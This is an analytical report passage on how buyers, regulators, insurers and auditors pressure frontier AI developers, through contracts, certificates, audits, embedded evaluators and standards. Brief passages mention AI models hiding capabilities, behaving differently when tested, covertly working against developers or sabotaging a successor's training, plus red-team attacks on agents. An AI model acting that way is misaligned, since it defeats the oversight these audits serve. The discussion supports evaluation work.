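The U.S. government got more concessions. Its purchasing agency, the General Services Administration, approved an amended version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* in April 2026. Compared with the May 2025 text, the amended version removes the government's duty to indemnify OpenAI, adds a refund if OpenAI discontinues a service the government has paid for, and bans training on government data more explicitly. OpenAI also gave up the right to suspend the service solely because the customer had broken its policies. The 12-month liability cap remains, with exceptions for fraud and for injuries or deaths caused by negligence.

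The law required some of these changes, though bargaining power may explain others. Federal agencies generally can't promise to cover a supplier's losses without limit, and federal law sets its own procedure for contract disputes. OpenAI had to accept both to sell to the government.

### Rules that banks can't negotiate away

Banks in the European Union are in a similar position under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which since January 2025 has required financial companies to manage the risks of the technology they depend on. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) lists DORA's main subjects as IT risk management, incident reporting, resilience testing and the risk from outside suppliers, and adds that the law encourages companies to share information about cyber threats.

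DORA prescribes much of the contract between a bank and a technology supplier. Every such contract must cover data protection, help with incidents, cooperation with supervisors and the bank's right to terminate. Contracts for "critical or important" functions must also give the bank and its supervisor unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the supplier. They must also require the supplier to report developments that could seriously affect the service, and to keep providing it for a transition period when the bank leaves.

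An EU bank that signs without these rights breaks the law, so its threat to leave a supplier that refuses them is believable. The supplier would lose that sale, and probably the sales to every other EU bank that needs the same service.

Suppliers have responded with standard documents. The data-analysis software company SAS publishes a *Contract Checklist for the EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* (2025), which matches DORA's requirements to SAS's terms, including an addendum for regulated customers. Commvault, which sells data-protection software, has a *Financial Sector Addendum (DORA)* that gives customers, their auditors and their regulators "comprehensive rights" to instruct and monitor the company. These documents are good evidence that regulation changes what suppliers will sign, though neither company is a frontier developer.

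Developers have some room to avoid DORA's strongest audit rights, which apply only to services that support "critical or important" functions. CodeRabbit, which makes an AI coding tool, accepts in its *DORA Addendum* that DORA covers its service but states that the service doesn't directly support any critical or important function. If that is right, a bank's contract with CodeRabbit doesn't need those rights. A bank that relies on the tool to check its payment system's code might disagree, and DORA makes the bank responsible for classifying its own functions.

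The standard audit rights at Anthropic and OpenAI also fall short of DORA's requirements for critical functions, because both companies limit the scope and frequency of audits. A bank that wants to use their models for such a function needs extra terms from the developer or the cloud company that resells the model. Regulated customers have influenced products too. OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* announced record-keeping tools in 2024 to help customers in finance, healthcare and other regulated industries meet logging and audit requirements.

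British and American rules put less pressure on suppliers. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, expects them to secure access and audit rights in important outsourcing contracts and to tell it if a supplier refuses. In 2023, the main U.S. bank regulators issued joint, non-binding guidance on due diligence, contract terms, monitoring and exit. The regulators acknowledge that a bank may be unable to get the terms it wants, and say it should then consider whether it can accept the remaining risk or should find another supplier. They also note that banks may get better terms by negotiating as a group.

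### JPMorgan Chase's open letter

In April 2025, Patrick Opet, chief information security officer of JPMorgan Chase, the largest U.S. bank, published *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025). The letter criticised how companies sell software as a service, which runs on the supplier's computers and reaches customers over the internet. Over the previous three years, several of the bank's suppliers had suffered security incidents, and the bank had cut some of them off from its systems.

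Opet's letter was about software suppliers in general, and it described AI as making an existing problem worse. One example was an AI tool that organises people's calendars by connecting directly to a company's email. An attacker who broke into the tool could read confidential messages. Opet asked suppliers to treat security as at least as important as new products, to make the secure settings the default, and to give continuous evidence that their protections work instead of relying on yearly compliance checks. Opet also wanted customers to have more control, for example by running the software on their own machines, and urged other buyers to reject the current ways of connecting outside software to their systems unless suppliers offered something better.

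The letter got a lot of attention. Security consultants quoted in Computer Weekly's *Current SaaS delivery model a risk management nightmare, says CISO* agreed with it and complained that suppliers often reserve secure sign-in and detailed activity logs for their most expensive plans. Shashoua (2025) was still writing about the reaction in August, in *Third-Party Risk Alarm*.

Evidence that anyone changed their behaviour is much harder to find. In SC Media's *Why JP Morgan Chase’s Patrick Opet’s letter at RSAC hit a nerve*, Amir Khayat, who heads a security company, writes that the letter "has already moved teams into action" but names no supplier that changed its product and no buyer that turned one down. His company had examined 70 popular online software products and found that only 45% met basic standards for activity logs. That supports Opet's complaint but can't show whether the letter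 improved anything.

JPMorgan's letter may have had little direct effect because it contained no specific threat, unlike Gap's warnings to failing factories. JPMorgan named no supplier, set no deadline and didn't say which contracts it would end. It may have made such threats in private negotiations, but outsiders can't check.

### The EU's model clauses

Buyers could save effort by copying ready-made clauses. In March 2025, the Public Buyers Community, a European Commission initiative, published model clauses for public bodies that buy AI. Wall explains in *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* that there is a full version for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk and a light version for others. Both cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, cybersecurity and immediate correction of faults. The full version also requires the supplier to have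 a quality management system and to show before delivery that the product meets the rules, and it sets out audits in detail.

The clauses are voluntary, but Wall, a lawyer, writes that they are "rapidly becoming a reliable source of best practice standards" for private companies. The article gives no figures and names no company that has adopted them, so this is better read as a lawyer's impression than as evidence of wide private use. Wall also thinks even the light version would be excessive for many purchases, and that suppliers' existing security and data protection terms would often meet the same requirements.

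The clauses fit some purchases better than others. A company buying a finished tool for screening job applicants could use most of the high-risk version, because the supplier controls the product and knows its purpose. A frontier developer selling access to a general-purpose model doesn't know what each customer will build with it, so it would have good reason not to promise that every resulting product will meet the rules. The integrator is better placed to make that promise, but would need information about the model that the developer isn't obliged to provide under its standard terms.

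## Can demand for certificates and audits bring outside checks on developers?

A bank that can't inspect a frontier developer itself could rely on an outside party with the access to do so. Buyers already use certificates that cover how a supplier manages AI and reports that cover how it protects data, but neither involves much testing of the AI itself. Insurers and AI safety researchers have proposed checks that go further, and in late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

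### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so it sets out how an organisation must run a process, not how well its product must perform. The organisation first decides which of its AI systems the process will cover. It then writes an AI policy, gives named people responsibility for it, assesses each system's risks and likely effects on people, and chooses measures to deal with them. An annex lists 38 possible measures, or controls, on subjects such as data quality, record-keeping and suppliers. The organisation can leave out a control if it explains why. Google tells customers on Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page that the standard doesn't mandate specific AI controls.

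Certification is a statement by an outside auditor that an organisation meets a standard. For a first certificate, the auditor reads the organisation's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people do what the documents describe. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year.

Suppose a developer's policy requires staff to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a senior manager to approve the result before release. The auditor can ask for a few recent models' test records and approvals, but doesn't rerun the test, judge whether its questions were hard enough or decide what score would be too dangerous. A model that gives more dangerous help than a competitor's could pass, as long as the developer assessed the risk and followed its own rules. A missing approval would count against the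 developer even if the model were harmless.

CEPA, a think tank that works on European policy, cautions that a certificate doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT is accurate, that nobody can misuse Claude or that Gemini is free from bias. Companies' announcements can obscure these limits. Anthropic (2025) lists "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the main elements of the system its certificate validates. A customer could easily think the auditor tested Claude, when the auditor checked that Anthropic has a process for testing it.

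A buyer also has to check what the certificate covers, because a certificate for one product is no evidence about another. According to *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026), an online guide to the standard, an organisation must define which AI systems and which stages of their life cycle are in scope, and whether it builds each system or only uses it.

### Who asked for the certificates?

The standard came out in December 2023, and the large cloud companies and Anthropic adopted it quickly. In November 2024, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced a certificate covering four services, including Bedrock, through which Amazon resells other companies' models. A surveillance audit a year later produced no findings. Google Cloud followed on December 18, 2024 (Manfra, 2024), and Anthropic on January 13, 2025. Microsoft has a certificate for the models it offers through its Azure cloud and for its Security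 Copilot product.

OpenAI seems to have been later. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* states that the company maintains an ISO/IEC 42001 management system for its consumer and business products and models, but gives no date. The earliest sighting was on June 10, 2026, when stackposture, a small site that tracks suppliers' certificates, found the standard on OpenAI's customer portal.

No general law required these companies to get certified, so they probably did it at least partly to please customers. AWS says its certificate gives customers "further assurances", and Anthropic hoped that its own would reassure partners and the public. Salesforce, an integrator, calls its certificate "a big deal" for customers of its AI agents. These statements are decent evidence that sellers expect customers to care, but much weaker evidence that any customer would have refused to buy without a certificate. None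 of the three companies names such a customer in these statements.

The best evidence of an actual requirement comes from Microsoft's rules for its own suppliers. Schellman, an auditing firm, explains how ISO/IEC 42001 matches the AI requirements that Microsoft added to its data protection rules for suppliers, who need a "green status" to stay in good standing. Schellman sells both ISO certificates and assessments for Microsoft's programme, and it issued Anthropic's certificate, so it has good reason to present certification as useful. The existence of Microsoft's requirements is therefore more credible than Schellman's advice about how to meet them. But Microsoft is a major seller of AI, so its purchasing rules are weak evidence of what banks or airlines demand.

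Certification might also spread along the supply chain. A bank with its own ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has to manage the risks of the AI it buys, which gives it a reason to question its suppliers. According to the online guide, developers don't necessarily share enough information for a thorough evaluation. The easiest option is for the bank to accept the integrator's certificate and for the integrator to accept the developer's. All three companies could then hold valid certificates even though none of their auditors had tested the model.

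### The precedent of SOC 2

SOC 2, a report on a supplier's security, is older and much more familiar to software buyers. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants introduced it in the early 2010s, when companies were moving their data onto suppliers' computers. Customers had been asking those suppliers for an older report, designed to check controls that affect a client's financial statements. SOC 2 was designed for security, with optional parts on availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A Type 2 report covers whether the supplier's controls worked over a period of months, whereas a Type 1 report covers a single date.

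Software companies generally get a SOC 2 report because their customers' purchasing departments ask for one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, credit such standardised reports with enabling wide adoption of cloud computing. Buyers no longer had to investigate every supplier themselves, and a supplier could answer most of their questions with one document.

Frontier developers have joined this routine. On OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, customers can begin a security review and request the company's SOC 2 report. One report covers the first half of 2025 and the next covers the year to June 2026, with no gap between them. ISO/IEC 42001 seems less central to these reviews. *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight of OpenAI's enterprise products against SOC 2 and two older ISO standards, for information security and privacy, but not against ISO/IEC 42001. This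 may be because OpenAI's AI management system covers its whole product range, which would make a product-by-product list pointless.

A SOC 2 Type 2 report gives a careful buyer more information than an ISO certificate does. It describes the supplier's controls, how the auditor tested them and any failures the auditor found, while an ISO certificate mostly records that the organisation passed and what the audit covered. A bank could use an AI audit in the style of SOC 2 to learn which safeguards the auditor had tried to break and how often those attempts succeeded.

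SOC 2 is a hopeful precedent for getting buyers to demand better evidence of product safety, but less so for wide-scale risk, because buyers asked for it to protect their own data. It also hasn't ended complaints about suppliers' security. SOC 2 reports had been routine for years when, in 2025, Patrick Opet of JPMorgan Chase criticised reliance on yearly compliance checks.

### AIUC-1 and the price of insurance

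The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up launched in 2025, combines a certificate with insurance. Its standard, AIUC-1, applies to AI agents and covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. To get the certificate, a company must show that it has suitable policies, and testers attack the agent, for example by trying to make it reveal another customer's data, invent a refund policy or use a tool without permission. The company must repeat the technical tests every quarter to keep its certificate, so the results should reflect the current product more closely than those of a yearly audit.

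The insurance is supposed to tie premiums to test results. Say a bank's agent makes a million refund decisions a year and gets one in 10,000 badly wrong, at an average cost of $5,000. The insurer expects to pay $500,000 a year in claims. If the agent's maker fixes a fault and new tests show that the error rate has halved, expected claims fall to $250,000. The insurer can then cut the premium by up to $250,000 without losing money, which gives the bank a reason to prefer the safer agent even if the bank knows nothing about testing.

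These figures are invented, and real insurers would need years of claims to judge confidently how well tests predict losses. The mechanism suits frequent, fairly small errors. Misuse of the model elsewhere would produce no claim on the bank's policy, so a safeguard against it would earn the bank no discount.

The early AIUC-1 certificates went to sellers of agents, including the voice-AI company ElevenLabs and the automation-software company UiPath. Neither trains frontier models. AIUC has said that its tests helped Ada, which makes customer-service agents, win a large social media company as a customer. Sales like that would give sellers a commercial reason to get certified, but AIUC sells the tests, and its account doesn't establish whether the customer would have bought from Ada anyway.

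Some insurers are excluding AI risk from their policies, while others are selling cover for it. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for U.S. insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in business liability policies, available from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that could apply to almost any use of AI. Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for AI that underperforms. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London for losses from faulty AI tools. The policy pays only if a tool performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it.

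Insurance exclusions for AI could make buyers more demanding. A bank whose ordinary policy no longer covers its chatbot must bear any losses itself or buy separate cover, and the insurer providing that cover can require tests first. If the bank bears the losses itself, nobody gains leverage over the developer.

### AVERI's proposal for audits of developers

AIUC-1 certifies the agent a buyer uses, which may be several companies removed from the developer. Miles Brundage and his colleagues want audits of the developers themselves. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which led the work. He and his co-authors define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside check of whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and whether its practices meet relevant standards, using secure access to non-public information.

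The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. It would also examine the whole company, including the models staff use internally and how managers make safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues argue that nobody can fully trust an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model unless someone has audited the model too.

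Four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1, the best practice at the start of 2026, is a time-limited audit, mainly of a particular system, in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more private information, takes less on trust and assesses risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. An AAL-4 auditor would check the company continuously and could rule out significant deception.

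Suppose a developer claims that it blocks requests for help with biological weapons on all its products. An AAL-1 auditor might test one product and accept the developer's word that the others use the same filter. An AAL-2 auditor would look for evidence in the company's records and interview staff. An AAL-4 auditor would have to be able to rule out that the company had hidden an unfiltered version. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

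The commercial argument for audits is that they would let customers tell careful developers from careless ones. An audit would also help a bank show a court that it took reasonable care in choosing its supplier, at a time when the legal meaning of reasonable care is unsettled. An insurer could offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models, as AIUC has proposed. Investors might want audits too, because a serious incident at one company could damage the whole industry, much as the Three Mile Island accident set back nuclear power.

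Many of the paper's dozens of authors work for organisations that might carry out these audits or gain from them, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC itself. Their argument could still be right, but their prediction that buyers will reward audited developers needs evidence from actual buyers.

### How an audit could become a condition of business

A bank might decide to buy only products whose underlying model comes from a developer that has passed an AAL-2 audit in the past year. It would put that condition in its contract with the integrator. The integrator can't audit the developer, so it would ask the developer for an audit report. If enough integrators and direct customers asked for the same report, the developer would have a reason to hire an auditor.

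The auditor would sign a confidentiality agreement, inspect records, interview staff and test models. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the developer's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while outsiders get a summary. The bank's risk team would check the summary for the level of assurance, the risks covered and the model versions tested. A developer without a report would lose the sale unless the bank waived its condition.

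New models would make this harder. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models, so a yearly audit could easily miss the model that a bank is about to buy. Brundage and colleagues propose examining slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, reviewing major changes when they happen, and monitoring the rest automatically. They also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The bank would then need a plan for a chatbot whose model lost its audited status. A contract could allow a few weeks for a new review, but too long a grace period would make the audit requirement meaningless.

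The scope of the audit matters even more. A bank mostly wants to know whether the model is reliable and whether its data is safe, and developers could offer a cheaper audit covering only those subjects. If the standard certifies only developers audited on every category of risk, a bank that asks for the certificate for its own protection also pays for checks on misuse elsewhere. This bundling could partly solve the externality problem, because the bank's money would support tests for biological weapons risks even if the bank didn't care about them. It would work only if enough buyers insisted on the full audit when a narrower one would meet their own needs.

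Even a complete audit of the model on sale could miss serious risks, because the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a dangerous model could also cause harm inside the developer long before release, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. Customers have no obvious reason to ask about a model they can't buy yet, so whoever sets the audit's scope would have to include unreleased models.

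### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The outside access that developers granted in late 2026 comes closer to AVERI's proposal than ISO certification does. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from the nonprofit METR. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what the six-person team publishes. It can still require some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

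A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Their access is narrower. Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the assessments but complains that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic.

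The table compares the five arrangements.

| Evaluator | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess the risks of building Anthropic's models | Employee-like access for six people; Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
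| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff and can request redactions |

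These terms are probably an improvement for OpenAI's evaluators. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post METR (2026) published in June on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the November agreement, Transluce has editorial control of its report, apart from redactions and a ban on publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete report.

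### Secrecy, skill and payment

METR's first months inside Anthropic show how serious the confidentiality problem can be. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, telling them it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

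METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and to explain whether its findings depended on that evidence. Apollo Research has a similar right at OpenAI. It can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential.

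A bank can probably accept this secrecy if it trusts the evaluator. It doesn't need to know a developer's training methods to decide whether to buy a chatbot, and few banks could interpret the details. The bank could ask for a conclusion, the level of assurance and a list of what the evaluator couldn't see or publish. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and a purchasing team could ask every developer for the same disclosure. But secrecy stops other experts from checking the evaluator's conclusion, which matters more when the evaluator is uncertain. METR is very uncertain here. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

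There may also be too few people with the skill to do this work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR worked on the assessment for eleven weeks with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews. That is a small team for a company with Anthropic's revenue. Experienced auditors of management systems couldn't easily fill the gap, because checking whether a manager signed a form takes different skills from detecting whether a model is hiding what it can do. ISO and IEC published a standard for firms that certify AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42006, only in July 2025, after Anthropic, AWS and Google Cloud had received their certificates. The standard should make auditors more competent, but it won't make them experts in testing frontier models.

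Steady demand from buyers could ease the shortage of qualified auditors by giving firms a reason to train more people, as green building rules seem to have done in Californian cities. But demand could also grow faster than expertise, and buyers might then accept superficial audits, since most of them can't tell these from thorough ones.

Payment creates another conflict. A developer that pays for its own audit can choose an auditor known to be lenient, and an auditor that gives a big client a failing result may not be hired again. Companies seeking ISO certificates can choose a lenient certifier in the same way. To limit the problem, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, and that people wait before moving between auditors and developers. They also want the industry to explore other ways to pay for audits. Buyers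 could contribute to a shared fund that picks the auditor, for example, though each buyer would be tempted to let the others pay.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, apart from free access to AI models, which it used mostly to analyse data. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI either, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work, although he also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a possible sale to OpenAI for more than $5 billion.

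Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. METR did announce that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence, which counts somewhat against the charge that METR is too friendly. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR has no legal power to stay on as an evaluator.

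### Did customers ask for the evaluators?

There is no good public evidence that enterprise buyers led Anthropic or OpenAI to accept outside checks. Anthropic explains METR's access by first citing a commitment that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in September. It also cites the White House accord, in which several developers promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to safety. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also presents its assessments as fulfilling the accord. He traces Altman's pledge to Amodei's and says no one was forcing OpenAI to act. Politics and rivalry between the two companies explain the timing better than sales do.

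A year earlier, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI had given more general reasons for outside assessments, arguing that they help confirm safety claims, guard against blind spots and build trust. Customers may be among the people whose trust it wants, and some may have privately asked for such assessments, though that would be hard for outsiders to tell.

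The closest link to enterprise buyers is Accenture, a consultancy that helps large companies adopt AI, including Claude. Anthropic also names it as an evaluator, alongside the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. Accenture knows what large companies want from AI suppliers, and many of them already trust its advice. But it earns money when they adopt Claude, which gives it a reason to avoid alarming them. Its appointment might reflect what customers want, but it isn't evidence that any customer asked for an outside evaluator.

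Customers could still make it harder for a developer to withdraw an evaluator's access. A large buyer's contract could require the developer to keep an independent evaluator, tell customers if the evaluator loses access, and let them leave without penalty if that happens. The buyer wouldn't need to understand the evaluator's work or see any secrets. Such a clause would give METR some of the protection that Gyges says it lacks, because Anthropic would risk losing business if it ended METR's access.

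## What part do corporate adopters play in standards bodies?

An auditor can check a supplier only against what a standard requires, so it matters who writes the standard. Enterprise buyers can join the formal committees, but companies that sell AI usually have stronger reasons to do the work. Buyers can also write their own documents and hope that suppliers follow them. U.S. banks have put a lot of effort into writing their own.

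### How a company gets its wording into a standard

ISO and IEC write their AI standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, in a joint committee called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution, rather than companies, and each participating country has one vote. A British bank that wants to influence a standard would therefore join the institution's own AI committee, which decides how the UK votes and nominates experts to the international working groups that write the drafts.

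Suppose a bank wants a standard that requires suppliers to warn customers before changing a model. If no suitable project exists, someone has to propose one, the participating countries have to approve it, and several of them have to promise experts. A working group then writes a draft. The national bodies comment on it, and for each comment they identify a clause, explain the problem and suggest new wording. The group works through the comments one at a time, and there can be hundreds. In the main international ballot, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process commonly takes about three years from proposal to publication.

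The committee also has to reach consensus, which means that no important group still firmly opposes a substantial part of the text and that the committee has tried to reconcile the different views. A persistent expert can therefore delay a clause without having the votes to defeat it. A supplier's expert might only need to get "shall" changed to "should" in the bank's clause. In an ISO standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so the supplier could then ignore the clause and still meet the standard.

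The European committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, works much the same way, except that larger countries' votes count for more. The European Commission asked for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, so the committee's wording could largely determine how companies comply with those rules. The standards are late, which became one reason to postpone the rules.

Staff time is the main cost of taking part. If a specialist costs a bank $250,000 a year and spends a quarter of that time on one standard for three years, the bank pays $187,500, plus travel. A large bank can easily afford that but may prefer to free-ride on another buyer's work. A supplier gets more for its money because a single clause could affect every sale of its product. The supplier also probably employs people who already know the subject, whereas the bank's few AI specialists are busy with its own systems.

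Experts in ISO working groups are supposed to contribute as individuals, and national delegations are supposed to present their country's position. But employers generally pay for the experts' time, and an expert whose employer stops paying will probably stop attending. If a bank pays for someone to attend every SC 42 meeting for three years, that person may well end up editing the text, even though the bank can't buy a vote.

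### Who takes part?

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, published *Bias baked in*, which identified 143 members of JTC 21. Of these, 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google all had staff on the committee.

The Observatory's count of people on JTC 21 groups them by the kind of organisation they work for, so it doesn't show how many represent adopters. An engineer at a carmaker that buys AI would be in the same corporate group as an engineer at Microsoft. Consultants are even harder to place, because a membership list doesn't show whether their clients sell AI, buy it or want help with certification. The grouping makes sense for the Observatory's purpose, which was to find out how far industry outnumbers the public's representatives. The figures are good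 evidence that companies greatly outnumber civil society on the committee, but they don't show whether banks and manufacturers have much of a presence.

The number of members a group has on a committee is also only a rough guide to its influence, because one person who edits a draft may have more effect on it than ten who rarely comment. A more useful study would sort members by whether their employer sells models, builds products on them, sells advice or audits, or only uses AI, and then trace whose comments changed the text.

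It is also hard to tell how much corporate adopters contributed to NIST's AI consortium, which NIST launched in February 2024 with more than 200 organisations to help develop guidance on testing and safety. The members included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Mastercard, Visa and BP. NIST described the membership as a mixture of AI creators and users, academics, researchers and civil society groups. This puts creators and users in the same category, and there seems to be no published study that separates them. Large adopters clearly had access to the consortium, but a company can join mainly to hear what others are planning.

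### Finance writes its own framework

American banks are better organised than most adopters. American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* describes the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council (FSSCC) as the industry-led, private half of a partnership with government. The public half is a committee of federal and state financial regulators. Together they formed an oversight group on AI, whose executive members included William Demchak, chief executive of PNC, a large U.S. bank, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI*.

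The group produced six sets of documents, two in February 2026 and the other four by late March (ABA Banking Journal, *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions*, 2026). They include papers on fraud, identity checks and how to explain a model's output, and a lexicon of AI terms meant to help with tasks such as contract negotiation. Shared definitions could help a bank when, for example, a contract requires notice of a "material model change." If the two sides define that term differently, the bank may not get the notice it expected.

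The longest document is probably the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which adapts NIST's general 2023 framework. More than 100 financial institutions helped shape it, with input from NIST and other agencies, ExecutiveGov reports. It contains 230 controls under NIST's four headings: govern, map, measure and manage (Braswell, *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026).

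A bank starts with a questionnaire about its stage of AI adoption. It then uses a table of controls and risks, a guidebook for implementing the controls, and a reference guide with examples of evidence that a control is working. For a customer chatbot, the bank would set up a process under control Govern 6.1.1 for choosing outside AI products, with criteria for security, privacy and contracts. After the purchase, it would monitor the supplier's risks and compliance with the contract under Manage 3.1.5. A risk manager could use the two controls to justify asking an integrator for test results, and later for notice of changes.

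The framework is voluntary, so a supplier can refuse these requests without breaking any rule. ZwillGen, a law firm, treats it as a practical template companies can use to show they are managing AI responsibly. A bank may well find it easier to defend its decisions to a supervisor if it has followed a document that regulators helped write. That gives the framework some influence, although nobody has yet published good evidence of how suppliers respond to it.

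NIST's own work in 2026 could be more demanding. In April, it began developing a critical-infrastructure version of its framework, and it later asked for public comment on a draft framework for testing and evaluating AI systems, according to Watson's *AI Is Becoming a Bank Risk-Control Problem, Not Just a Tech Experiment* (2026). PYMNTS's *NIST Push Could Give Banks a Common Test for AI Vendors* (2026) suggests that a NIST effort could help banks decide what evidence a supplier must provide before they approve its product. Commenting on a NIST draft costs far less than sending someone to a committee for three years, so it may suit adopters better.

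### The data label, worked through

The finance group's most specific demand on suppliers is a "nutrition label" for data. According to a March 2024 Treasury report, quoted by The Washington Times (2024), financial institutions wanted a standard description of what data an outside supplier had used to train a generative AI model, where that data came from and what would happen to data that customers submitted.

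PNC took an early interest in the nutrition label. *Establishing Governance in AI* (Lindway, 2024), a set of slides by one of its executives, lists one under data quality and sourcing in the bank's own governance of generative AI. PNC also chaired the FSSCC at the time. The slides are from April 2024, a month after the Treasury's report, so it isn't clear whether PNC inspired the proposal or picked it up from others. Two years later, PNC and an FSSCC working group jointly wrote the finance group's label, a fairly clear case of an adopter helping to write a document for its whole industry.

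The FSSCC's version is a structured way to evaluate the quality of data used in AI, and a bank can apply it to its own data as well as a supplier's. The three things that institutions asked for in 2024 illustrate the basic idea. Suppose a supplier offers a bank a tool that predicts whether small businesses will repay their loans. The entries below are invented.

| What the bank asks | What the supplier fills in | What the bank can decide |
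|---|---|---|
| What data trained the model? | 4 million loan applications from 2015 to 2021, with a record of who repaid | Test the tool on the bank's recent loans, because the data ends before interest rates rose in 2022 |
| Where did the data come from? | Three U.S. lenders, under licence; two-thirds from one lender in Texas | Check accuracy in Ohio, where the bank lends, and ask whether the licences allow this use |
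| What happens to data the bank submits? | The supplier keeps it for 30 days and trains on it unless the customer opts out | Make the opt-out and deletion after 30 days conditions of the contract |

If the first answer shows that 3% of borrowers in the supplier's data failed to repay, but the bank's current rate is 6%, the tool may give risky applicants scores that look safe. The bank could then limit the tool to small loans, have staff review every application it approves, ask the supplier to adjust it, or decide not to buy it. Without the label, the bank might discover the problem only when borrowers stopped paying.

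The second answer could matter for fairness as well as accuracy. If the Texas lender served few businesses in poor neighbourhoods, the tool might be less reliable for applicants from similar areas, and the bank would know to test for that. The bank would need results from its own applicants to tell whether the tool treats them unfairly, because the label alone can't show this.

Blank answers can also be useful, because a bank could require the second answer and reject any supplier that leaves it out. That would be hard on small suppliers that bought data without keeping good records, though a bank has good reason to avoid a lender's data that the supplier had no right to use.

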